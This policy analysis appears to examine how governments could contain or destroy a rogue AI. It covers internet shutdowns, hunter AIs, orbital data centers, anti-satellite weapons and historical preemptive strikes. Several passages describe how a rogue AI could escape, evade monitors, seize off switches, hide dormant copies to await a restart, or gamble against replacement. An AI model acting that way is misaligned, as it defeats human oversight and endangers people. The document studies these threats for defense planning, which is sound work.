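Vermeer thinks AI-based tools are somewhat more likely to work than the other two options, but they don't exist yet. One idea, which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin". These programs would spread from computer to computer and use up processing power that the AI needs. They would have to break into computers, keep adapting to new surroundings, and compete with an AI that was trying to delete them.

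Ideally, people could switch the vermin off after the crisis. But the rogue AI might find the off switch and use it first, so Vermeer treats the switch as optional. Without one, the vermin might keep wasting much of the world's computing power even after the rogue AI was gone.

The other idea is a hunter/killer AI, which would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would need enough freedom to beat an opponent that ignored all rules, yet it would have to stay under human control. Vermeer suspects these requirements may be incompatible. If the hunter also escaped human control, people would face a second rogue AI, built to break into computers.

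The hunter AI would have a large advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI relied on stolen machines. This advantage would shrink if the rogue AI had taken over large data centers or was paying for its own.

Finding the copies could be harder than deleting them. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, Anthropic described testing AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitors reliably caught only eight, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Newer monitors may well be better, but these were watching for misbehavior inside a cooperative company. Anyone looking for the copies would have to search strangers' computers for an AI that might be dormant.

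Vermeer suggests combining several measures, starting with the hunter, then shutting down the internet to limit whatever survives, and using HEMP only as a last resort. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, would mostly save tools such as the hunter until after containment, because they can't immediately cut an AI off from computers, networks or power. The rogue AI can keep spreading during the hunt if the hunter goes first, but if the internet is shut down first, the hunter can't easily reach the copies it is supposed to delete, and people may have to carry it from site to site.

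### Would the damage hurt people more than the AI?

Gruetzemacher divides the response into containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, and neutralization, which removes the threat so that people can safely turn systems back on. If they turn them back on too early, they face roughly the same threat as before. An AI could prepare for the restart by hiding dormant copies and leaving a simple program that waits for signs that the emergency is over.

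In a toy model, the effect of a partial internet shutdown depends on how much it slows each side. Suppose a rogue AI has 10,000 copies. Each day it adds 10 percent more, and people find and delete 6 percent, so the number grows by 4 percent a day. The shutdown cuts the AI's copying to 2 percent a day. It also cuts deletion to 3 percent, because defenders can't share what they learn, so the number of copies falls by 1 percent a day.

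At that rate, it would take about two and a half years to get down to the last copy. If governments gave up after one year and restored the internet, about 255 copies would remain, and their number would return to 10,000 in roughly three months. If the shutdown hindered people as much as the AI, and they could delete only 1.2 percent of the copies a day, the number of copies would keep growing, though more slowly than before.

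If people had prepared a separate communications network and could keep deleting 6 percent of copies a day during the shutdown, the last copy would be gone in about seven and a half months. The constant rates are unrealistic because the last copies would probably be the best hidden, but preparation could matter as much as the shutdown.

Gruetzemacher argues for this kind of preparation, which he calls resilience. If countries had secure food supplies, medicine and backup power, an emergency shutdown would do less harm and leaders would be more willing to order one. He adds that resilience might deter a rogue AI by making it less confident that a takeover would succeed. That may work on an AI that can wait, but he notes that one expecting its developers to replace it soon might take large risks anyway.

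He also proposes that governments restrict networks or cut power on a large scale once the damage from the incident exceeds the damage the restrictions would cause. This rule is meant to keep the response proportionate, but governments following it would act too late against an AI that is still spreading. The AI might do little damage while copying itself to thousands of machines, and by the time it had done enough to justify a shutdown, the shutdown might no longer work. A better rule would compare the damage from acting with the damage officials expect if they wait, though they would have to make that estimate while uncertain about what the AI is and what it will do.

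The surest way to neutralize an AI would be to leave the internet off indefinitely, or to replace the world's computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage was already close to existential. If the AI stayed quiet, people would be strongly tempted to assume it was gone.

### What officials did in an exercise

RAND tested how American officials might handle such a crisis in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. It ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different people each time. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, the players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president.

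The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on the United States. It hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to decide what to recommend to the president without knowing who was responsible.

Their answers depended mostly on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time, so a wrong guess could have left it without the partner it needed most.

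Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. The players wanted to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

The second half took place a week later. Players now learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate. Players in all four sessions wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

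The players had no detailed list of which infrastructure was most vulnerable or how to unplug it, and no good way to shut down some systems without shutting down everything. Companies owned most of the equipment, and some of it came from foreign manufacturers, so the government would have needed both to cooperate at very short notice. One group realized that the AI had probably compromised the phone and computer networks they would use to coordinate the response. Players in every session wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis.

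They also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying robots that might be dangerous. Others worried that people would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

The players were pessimistic about stopping the AI, but the scenario practically guaranteed this by telling them it was already everywhere. RAND says it deliberately emphasized loss of control. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how officials would make decisions than of whether they could stop such an AI. It also made the players' task easier in one respect, because they learned for certain within a week that an AI was to blame, while real investigators might take months.

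### Stopping it while it is still local

Vermeer concludes that governments should rely mainly on prevention and on local and national actions agreed on in advance with other countries. Cutting the power to a data center is reversible and does far less harm than a nuclear explosion in space.

Cutting power works only on copies that officials can find, and backup generators may keep those running. These generators have enough capacity that the US government has started treating them as a resource for the grid. In May 2026, the energy secretary authorized PJM, which operates the grid in much of the eastern United States, to have data centers run their backup generators as a last resort in an emergency, according to Gibson Dunn's *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power* (2026).

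Colgan and colleagues describe four reasons why officials might have to cut the power. The developer might refuse to act, be unable to act, or have lost control of its own monitoring and passwords, or people might not agree quickly enough that there was an emergency. A capable AI could try to cause all four at once.

Local measures also get much harder as an AI spreads. Gruetzemacher doubts that an incident would often involve just two or three data centers, because the AI is either in one place, where the owner can probably deal with it, or has found a way to spread and could be in hundreds. A plan that adds data centers to the shutdown list one at a time would quickly fall behind.

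In 2024, CNAS suggested building advanced AI chips that stop working without a valid license. By withholding the license, governments could stop a rogue AI from using these chips in any country, without explosions or an internet shutdown. But the mechanism would have to withstand the AI's attempts to get around it, the countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate, and the AI could still use older chips without the mechanism. Someone would also have to control the licenses, and other countries might not want the United States to be able to switch off their computers.

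An AI is much easier to stop before it leaves its developer. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause any activity that an AI monitor reports as dangerous, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the report is a false alarm. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been plenty of time to shut down a few servers, but the estimate is OpenAI's own and concerns an incident the company already understood.

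## Could an AI running in orbit be attacked?

Companies have started putting AI chips on satellites, where nobody can cut the power or walk in and switch the machines off. So far there are very few chips. The American startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite in November 2025 with five Nvidia chips, including one H100, a type common in data centers. Engineers have used it to train a language model on the works of Shakespeare and to run one of Google's models, according to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026). On October 1, 2026, Google launched a test satellite with four of its own AI chips and about as much computing power as one server. Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?* reports that the chips can run for only about 15 minutes before they have to cool off.

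Neither satellite could run a very large model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the trillion-weight model in the earlier example needs 1,000 gigabytes. A Chinese group launched twelve satellites with AI processors in May 2025, but together they have only as much computing power as a handful of data center chips. For now, a government that wants to stop a dangerous AI does not need to plan for one running in orbit.

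That would change if SpaceX built everything it has permission to build. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, authorized the company to launch up to a million data center satellites, a network SpaceX calls Starmind. Only about 17,000 satellites of any kind are in orbit now, and about 11,000 of them belong to Starlink, SpaceX's internet service. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has promised a first launch in late 2027, according to The Straits Times' *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre*.

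The license gives SpaceX until November 2035 to launch the first 100,000 satellites. The company may never launch the full million. Satellite operators sometimes request more than they intend to use (HeadTopics, *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center*, 2026), and Amazon's rival satellite business has suggested that launching them all could take centuries.

Each satellite would use an average of 175 kilowatts for computing. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* calculates that a million of them would use about three times as much power as all the world's data centers do today, and that each could carry about 70 of Nvidia's newest chips. That is more than enough to run a trillion-weight model, so every satellite could hold a working copy of a powerful AI. SpaceX would need about 5,700 satellites to match the 1-gigawatt first phase of the Abu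 Dhabi campus.

Other companies have smaller plans. Starcloud has applied to launch up to 88,000 satellites. Google envisions clusters of 81 satellites, linked by lasers and flying within a radius of one kilometer. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, Google thinks these could become feasible around 2035, but only if launch prices fall from at least $1,500 per kilogram to about $200.

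FCC chairman Brendan Carr has already connected these satellites with superintelligence. In a statement quoted by Mathur in *Data centres in space?*, he called data centers "essential to sustaining America's leadership in SI" (superintelligence) and praised SpaceX for moving them beyond Earth. A rival that feared American dominance could reasonably take this to mean that the satellites were part of an American bid for superintelligence.

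### Ways to attack a satellite

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report*, an annual survey by an American group that studies space security, covers 13 countries and five kinds of weapon: missiles, hostile satellites, jamming, directed energy such as lasers, and cyberattack. States have so far used only non-destructive methods in active conflicts.

An anti-satellite missile launches from the ground, a ship or an aircraft and releases a small vehicle above the atmosphere. The vehicle steers itself into the satellite's path, and the collision destroys both.

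A hostile satellite can stay in orbit for months before it approaches its target. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said at the center's panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) that he worries most when such a satellite shares an orbital plane with another country's satellite, because it then needs little fuel to close in. In May 2026, Russia moved four military satellites close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*. Satellites like these could inspect the target, interfere with it or ram it, and its owner may not know which to expect.

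Jamming drowns out a satellite's radio signals, and spoofing sends false ones. The effects of both usually end when the attacker turns off the transmitter, so a government could use them to give a warning or buy time. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) describes how Iran spoofed Starlink terminals during protests in January 2026 and briefly knocked people offline. But an AI in orbit would keep running while its signals were jammed. Starmind's satellites are also supposed to communicate with each other by laser and use radio only as a backup, so an attacker would do better to jam the Starlink satellites that relay their data to the ground.

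A weak laser dazzles a satellite's camera for as long as it shines, and a stronger one ruins the camera permanently. This matters less for an AI satellite than for a spy satellite, but an AI satellite still needs sensors to keep its solar panels facing the sun and its laser links pointed at its neighbors. The Space Force thinks that by the mid-to-late 2020s China could have lasers that damage the satellite itself. China is also studying microwave weapons. Werner (2026), in *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems*, reports on a Chinese research paper about a powerful ground-based microwave system for use against satellites.

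Hackers can interrupt a satellite's service for an hour or send commands that disable it permanently. They can also attack equipment on the ground, as Russia did to the satellite company Viasat in 2022. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the first three years of the war in Ukraine. A constellation may be especially vulnerable because its thousands of identical satellites run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. But a rogue AI that controlled the constellation could also find and fix such flaws.

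AI satellites could be attacked for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, as data centers were in 2026. Starcloud's satellite already processes data for military satellites, and Russia has repeatedly said that commercial satellites may become legitimate targets if they serve military purposes.

### What states have shot down

Four countries have destroyed satellites with missiles, and each of them hit its own. Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* notes that no state has ever used such a missile on another state's satellite. The main cases are these:

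| Year | State and target | Altitude | Tracked debris | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | United States, Solwind | 555 km | 285 pieces | Testing a weapon for use against Soviet satellites |
| 2007 | China, Fengyun-1C | 865 km | about 3,500 | A test that China said was aimed at no country |
| 2008 | United States, USA 193 | about 250 km | 174 | Removing a hazard |
| 2019 | India, Microsat-R | about 300 km | 130 | Showing that India could protect its satellites |
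| 2021 | Russia, Cosmos 1408 | 470 km | over 1,800 | A weapons test that Russia said endangered no one |

"Tracked" debris is large enough to follow from the ground, which means roughly 10 centimeters across or more. Smaller pieces are far more numerous, and American officials expected the Russian test to produce hundreds of thousands of them, according to U.S. Space Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris* (2021). At orbital speed, a piece one centimeter across can wreck a satellite.

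How long debris stays in orbit depends mostly on altitude, because the thin air in low orbits gradually drags it down. The Chinese test was the highest, and Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) expects its debris to remain for decades. Secure World Foundation's *Russian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) reports that only about 67 pieces from the Russian test were left after a little over two years. Even a low intercept can leave debris in orbit for years. According to Secure World Foundation's *Indian Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024), the Indian collision threw some debris above 1,000 kilometers, and the last pieces took more than three years to fall, although Indian officials had said all of it would come down within 45 days.

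Starmind's license covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometers, so wreckage from its satellites would tend to last longer than most of the Russian debris. Near the top of that range, it would last at least as long as the Chinese debris.

The American destruction of USA 193 in 2008 is the nearest thing to a precedent for destroying a satellite to protect people. The spy satellite had failed soon after launch and was about to fall to Earth with some 450 kilograms of hydrazine, a toxic fuel. The Bush administration said the fuel tank might survive the fall and hurt someone. It announced its plan to shoot the satellite down in advance, which India did not do for its 2019 anti-satellite test, as Space.com's *India Says Its Anti-Satellite Weapon Test Created Minimal Space Debris* points out. The Navy then modified the software of three SM-3 missile defense interceptors, and one of them hit the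 satellite.

A government that lost control of an AI on its own satellite could follow much of this example by explaining the danger, warning other countries and then firing. But USA 193 was already falling, so the Navy could hit it at an altitude where most of the debris would soon burn up. A working Starmind satellite would be at least twice as high, and the government probably couldn't wait for it to come down. Unlike USA 193, which was dead, it would also be running an AI that might have copies elsewhere.

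Many people doubted the official reason at the time. The shot came 13 months after China's test and showed that the United States could do the same. Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) adds that no adversary can verify whether the Navy has modified other SM-3s in the same way. A foreign government would probably be even more suspicious of a strike on an AI satellite, because it could not check that the AI had been dangerous.

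The tests give no evidence of how a country would react if someone else's missile destroyed one of its satellites. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that country would see the attack as a clear use of force and might escalate.

### One satellite or thousands

An AI on one large satellite would be easier to destroy than an AI in a well-defended data center. The satellite's path is predictable, it can't maneuver much, and it has no air defenses. The Federation of American Scientists considers it an easier target than a ballistic missile, which can arrive at any time and may release decoys. Destroying the satellite would probably kill nobody directly, so leaders might find it more tempting than bombing a staffed data center. One of Google's planned satellite clusters would be almost as vulnerable, because debris from one satellite could hit others nearby.

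Suppose SpaceX had a constellation of 5,700 Starmind satellites with the same total computing power as the 1-gigawatt campus. A few raids might put the campus out of action, but destroying the constellation would take 5,700 interceptors, even if every one hit.

No country is known to have nearly that many. The United States planned to deploy 112 of the anti-satellite missiles it used in 1985 but built only 15. It now has 44 large ground-based interceptors and probably several hundred SM-3s, which it also needs for missile defense. China and Russia don't publish their numbers. If an attacker fired 500 interceptors and each destroyed a satellite, the constellation would lose about 9 percent of its satellites. By the earlier formula, that would set the owner back about a month if its computing power triples every year.

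An attacker might also be unable to destroy satellites fast enough. The Soviet Union wanted an air-launched missile system that could attack at least 24 satellites within 36 hours, or 16 a day. At that rate, an attacker would need almost a year to destroy 5,700 satellites and 17 years to destroy 100,000, and SpaceX could launch replacements in the meantime. Its Starship rocket can carry up to 60 of the next Starlink satellites, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026). Two full flights a week would launch 120 satellites, more than the 112 the attacker would destroy. However, Starship carried only 26 on each of its last two flights, and Starmind satellites may be bigger.

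The debris would be a disaster for everyone. If each of the 500 hits produced as many tracked pieces as Russia's test did, the total would be about 900,000. All the anti-satellite tests in history have produced 6,904 tracked pieces, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. About 1.2 million pieces of debris larger than one centimeter are in orbit today, most of them too small to track.

Enough debris could start a chain reaction, called the Kessler syndrome, in which each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions. Physics Today's *China raises stakes on space arms race* warns that it could limit satellites and human spaceflight for decades. In theory, an attacker could start such a cascade to destroy satellites that its missiles couldn't reach. But the cascade would take years, and the AI would keep running in the meantime. The attacker would also lose its own satellites. A country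 that depended little on space might accept that loss to stop a rival, and the whole world might accept it to stop a rogue AI.

Russian military writers have looked for cheaper ways to counter large satellite constellations. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein 2026), whose title refers to low Earth orbit, reviews their articles in a journal affiliated with the Russian defense ministry. One proposal is to put jamming satellites into the same orbits as strings of Starlink satellites, so that a single jammer could in theory disrupt the whole network. Another is to release clouds of material at an altitude of 5,000 to 8,000 meters to temporarily block signals between satellites and the ground. If either worked, it would cut the AI off without creating debris.

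### A nuclear weapon in orbit

Nuclear bombs are the only known weapons that could disable thousands of satellites at once. The United States learned this partly by accident from Starfish Prime, a test to study the effects of nuclear explosions at high altitude. On July 9, 1962, it set off a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometers above the Pacific. The Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion in a radiation belt that satellites repeatedly passed through. Over the following months, the radiation damaged or disabled roughly a third of the satellites then in low orbit.

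The satellites that Starfish Prime damaged included Ariel 1, Britain's first. The missile tests in the table all hit the testing country's own satellite, but Starfish Prime damaged an ally's without being aimed at any satellite. Its electromagnetic pulse also knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometers away. Vermeer considers using the same kind of pulse against AI on the ground.

The U.S. Space Force says that Russia is developing a satellite that could carry a nuclear weapon and threaten every satellite in orbit. President Putin said in 2024 that Russia opposes putting nuclear weapons in space, which the Outer Space Treaty forbids. CSIS's *Space Threat Assessment 2025* (2025) found no public information on how close Russia might be to launching such a weapon. Stein describes a Russian satellite in an unusual orbit, at the edge of low Earth orbit, that may have been testing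 how electronics cope with heavy radiation. The satellite appears to have failed.

Stein thinks the growth of American satellite constellations explains much of Russia's interest in nuclear anti-satellite weapons. Russia can't shoot down thousands of satellites one by one, and the United States is getting better at replacing them. A nuclear explosion would harm Russia's own satellites too, but Russia may think it has less to lose. By the same logic, a country that put its most important AI on a huge constellation to protect it from missiles would give its rivals another reason to build these weapons.

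Even a nuclear explosion might not stop an orbiting AI quickly. Satellites near the explosion would fail at once, but the rest would fail gradually as they absorbed radiation. Google has exposed its chips to a dose equal to five years in space and found that a restart usually fixed the resulting errors. If the explosion made radiation in low orbit a hundred times as strong, a satellite that could tolerate five years of normal radiation would last about 18 days. A rival state could do little with failing satellites, but a rogue AI might have more than two weeks to copy itself to computers on the ground.

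The explosion would endanger the astronauts on the American-led and Chinese space stations, along with weather, imaging and communications satellites that belong to dozens of countries. Nuclear powers might also fear for the satellites that warn them of a missile attack.

### Ground stations and rockets

An attacker could target a constellation's ground stations instead of its satellites. The satellites need these stations to receive work and return the results, so without them a rival state's orbital supercomputer would be almost useless to its owner. Some companies plan to send data between satellites and the ground by laser, which clouds can block, so they will probably rely on a modest number of stations in places with clear skies.

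Starmind would be harder to cut off, because its data would travel through Starlink, whose satellites can connect directly to millions of small dishes in homes, vehicles and military units. Destroying the main ground stations would greatly reduce the data that could get through, but a rogue AI might need only one working dish. Having SpaceX block the dishes would be more practical. Samson and Brett report that the company has already worked with Ukraine's government to stop Russian troops from using Starlink. SpaceX might not be able to block the dishes if the AI controlled Starlink.

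The satellites also wear out. Mediasat expects the next Starlink satellites to last about five years, and nobody can easily repair a broken radiator or replace a dead chip in orbit. If Starmind's satellites last as long, SpaceX would have to launch 20,000 replacements a year to maintain a constellation of 100,000, which would take more than 300 flights at 60 satellites each. If the launches stopped, the constellation would lose about a fifth of its satellites each year.

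Blocking launches is therefore a good way to stop an orbital AI project early, possibly without force. Companies without their own rockets have to buy space on someone else's. Google's test satellite flew on a SpaceX Falcon 9, and Starcloud's main difficulty is booking launches after that rocket retires in 2028, according to Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*. A launch company could refuse to carry the satellites, or its government could forbid the launch.

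A rival state with its own rockets would be harder to stop this way. China is aiming for 140 launches in 2026. An attacker would have to strike launch pads or rocket factories in China, which would be at least as provocative as bombing a data center there. The strikes would also not affect satellites already in orbit.

### Harder to stop than a data center?

How easily a rival state could destroy an AI in orbit depends on how the owner arranges the hardware. A few large satellites or tight clusters would be easier to destroy than a guarded campus on the ground, while thousands of separate satellites would be much harder. In orbit, as on land, training a large model works better when the chips are close together, but running copies of it does not. A state that trained its AI in orbit would therefore probably have to use large satellites or tight clusters. It could instead train the AI on the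 ground and send only the finished weights into space, but then a rival could bomb the training site before the AI was ready.

The owner's government would find it harder to shut down an AI in orbit than one on land. The six steps that Colgan and colleagues describe end with the utility cutting the power, but a satellite gets its power from the sun. If the AI ignored commands from the ground, the government couldn't send in soldiers as it could at a data center on land. Waiting for the satellites to fall would take years at 500 kilometers and centuries at 1,000. The FCC has postponed its decision on how SpaceX must dispose of Starmind satellites above 600 kilometers.

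A rogue AI only in orbit would at least be isolated. Everyone could see where its satellites were, and it would have no staff to deceive and no factories. If people could keep it from communicating with the ground, they could wait for its hardware to wear out. But an AI that reached the satellites from the ground would probably have left copies on the ground. Even if people spent months clearing those copies from the world's computers, one satellite might send the weights back down to the first dish that came back online. To be safe, people would have to keep that kind of satellite link closed for years, or destroy every satellite that might hold a copy.

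Engineers could restore the missing last step by giving each satellite a separate radio receiver that can disconnect the chips from the solar panels and that the main computer can't override. They would have to install it before launch. Its codes would also need careful guarding, because a rival who stole them could switch off the whole constellation without firing a missile.

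## What do earlier attacks on communications and weapons programs show?

Governments have often attacked an enemy's communications, and a few have bombed nuclear weapons programs or planned to. Cutting communications is a little like isolating a rogue AI from the internet. Bombing a weapons program is a much closer parallel to striking a rival state's AI project, because the attacker hopes to stop something dangerous before the rival finishes it. The four attacks on communications described here were all meant to start a war or help fight one, not to prevent one.

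### Cutting communications

On August 5, 1914, the day after Britain declared war on Germany, the British cable ship Alert pulled up five German telegraph cables in the English Channel and cut them. The original aim was mostly to stop Germany from communicating, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. According to the Naval Submarine League, the cuts severed many of Germany's links to its African colonies and forced it to send a great deal of traffic by radio from a powerful station at Nauen, near Berlin, which let the British intercept it. Britain also posted censors at cable stations from Cornwall to Hong Kong to delay or stop messages, including those of neutral countries.

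Germany never got the cables back during the war, but it kept communicating. It invested heavily in radio, according to 1914-1918-online's *wireless telegraphy*, and used the cables of neutral countries. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used an American diplomatic cable that ran through Britain to offer Mexico an alliance against the United States. British codebreakers read the message, which helped bring the United States into the war.

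The operation went so well partly because Britain and its companies controlled most of the alternatives. According to the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford, an enemy would have had to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. The museum also notes that British firms owned most of the equipment for cutting and repairing cables, and that the Royal Navy controlled the sea.

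Ashdown (2021), in *CS Alert*, argues that the episode can help people understand offensive cyber operations today. As a precedent for acting against a rogue AI, it is only partly encouraging. No government controls the internet as Britain controlled the cables. Germany could also still send short messages by radio, and short messages may be all that scattered copies of an AI need to work together. Forcing an AI onto a few channels might make it easier to monitor, but captured codebooks helped the British read German messages, and a superintelligence would probably use encryption that nobody could break.

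The American-led coalition that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 bombed Baghdad's main telephone exchange on the first night of the war. It wanted to cut Saddam Hussein off from his army and confuse his air defenses. The air defenses soon collapsed, but Saddam kept control of the army through couriers, radios and surviving cables. Iraqi troops still attacked the Saudi town of Khafji two weeks later, Iraq fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia until the last days of the war, and the order to leave Kuwait reached the troops there.

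Civilians had fewer other ways to communicate. More than four months after the ceasefire, a United Nations mission estimated that the bombing had damaged about 400,000 of Iraq's 900,000 telephone lines. The search for backup command posts also killed civilians. American planners mistook a building in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad for a military command bunker, and bombs killed more than 400 civilians sheltering inside.

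During the war over Kosovo, NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade on April 23, 1999. NATO said the station spread propaganda and that its equipment was part of the military's communications network. The attack killed 16 employees, and the station was back on the air in about three hours. NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, later said that NATO had known there were other ways to broadcast and that there was "no single switch to turn off everything." Broadcasting and running one copy of a finished AI both need little equipment, so destroying the main building may interrupt either one only briefly.

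The 2022 attack on the American satellite company Viasat was a cyberattack, which in theory gives an attacker more control over the damage. About an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, hackers disabled modems on a Viasat network that the Ukrainian military used. Western governments blamed Russia in May. A Ukrainian official first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the army had relied mainly on landlines, with the satellite link as a backup. As a result, nobody outside Ukraine can say with confidence how much the attack helped the invasion.

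Several thousand of the affected Viasat customers were in Ukraine, but tens of thousands were elsewhere in Europe. Operators also lost remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany, though the turbines kept producing power. The satellite was unharmed and Viasat stabilized the network within days, but by the end of March the company had sent out nearly 30,000 replacement modems. Ukraine didn't have to wait for them, because SpaceX's first Starlink terminals arrived within the week. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI through a cloud company might likewise find that the damage spread to other countries and the rival switched to another supplier.

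### The American debate about China

In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before it could produce a bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the decade. According to one of his officials, he wondered aloud whether an anonymous airplane could destroy the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

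When the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how to put pressure on China, their options included propaganda, commando raids, a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate and Washington would struggle to justify the attack to the world. He thought force would work better if the Soviet Union joined in or at least approved.

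American officials raised China's nuclear program with the Soviets in May and July 1963 and again in September 1964, without success. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. Taiwan was more eager and proposed sending commandos. Kennedy, who had approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to such distant sites without being shot down.

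Much of the enthusiasm came before anyone had analyzed the idea in detail. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then wrote two studies of it. The first concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China and China could not strike back. The second, finished in April 1964, compared four kinds of attack: American bombers, Taiwanese bombers, agents inside China and Taiwanese sabotage teams. He warned that the United States might not know about every site, and that an attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defenses, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

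On September 15, 1964, President Lyndon Johnson agreed with his advisers that letting the test happen was better than attacking without provocation. He was also running for election as the candidate of peace.

The intelligence was worse than the advisers knew. American analysts assumed China's first bomb would use plutonium, as the other nuclear powers' first bombs had, so they paid close attention to a suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou. A uranium plant at Lanzhou had been producing highly enriched uranium since January, but the analysts thought it was behind schedule. On October 15, CIA scientists said they expected a test within six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day, and Americans did not learn that it contained uranium until they analyzed the radioactive debris.

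A raid on Baotou alone would have left the plant that was making the bomb material untouched. American satellites and spy planes had photographed both sites, but the United States misjudged what they did and how far along they were. A government could make a similar mistake about AI if it assumed that its rival would develop AI the same way its own companies do. It might bomb the largest training cluster when a smaller site with better algorithms was closer to superintelligence.

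Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good, because China behaved cautiously once it had the bomb. George Rathjens, at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued at the time that Robert Johnson had underestimated both the damage that a few Chinese bombs could do to American cities and the value of discouraging other countries from following China. India did test a nuclear device in 1974, ten years after China.

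The debate shows leaders calling a rival's new weapon intolerable and then tolerating it. It's weaker evidence that they could tolerate a rival's superintelligence, because Johnson's reassurance rested on the enormous American lead in nuclear weapons. A government facing a rival's decisive strategic advantage would have no such lead.

### Iraq and Syria

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. The reactor's location was public knowledge and international inspectors visited it, but outsiders did not know whether Saddam would use it to make a bomb.

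Advocates of preventive strikes often cite Osirak as a success. The blog Duck of Minerva quotes a claim that the raid halted Saddam's nuclear ambitions for good. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, argues more carefully that the strikes on Iraq and later Syria delayed both programs much longer than the physical damage alone would have, because of what happened afterward.

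The political scientist Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the Osiraq raid substantially delayed Iraq's nuclear program, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium. Iraq would also have had to hide any production from French technicians and inspectors.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was very inefficient, yet after ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

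Her account explains how both sides can be partly right. The raid closed one route to a bomb and gave Saddam a stronger reason to try another in secret. Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what he would have done with the reactor, which nobody can know. The secret program ended only because he invaded Kuwait, lost the war that followed and had to admit inspectors, events Israel could not have planned on.

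Iraq's secrecy worked very well against the next attacker. When the 1991 air campaign began, the coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list, but inspectors later found more than twenty. If a strike on an AI data center persuaded the victim to continue in secret, the target list for a second strike might likewise omit most of the sites.

Israel's 2007 strike on Syria is the best example in favor of preventive strikes. On September 6, Israel destroyed a reactor that North Korea had helped Syria build in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but less confident that it was part of a weapons program, since they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Because of that doubt, President Bush declined to bomb it, and Israel acted alone.

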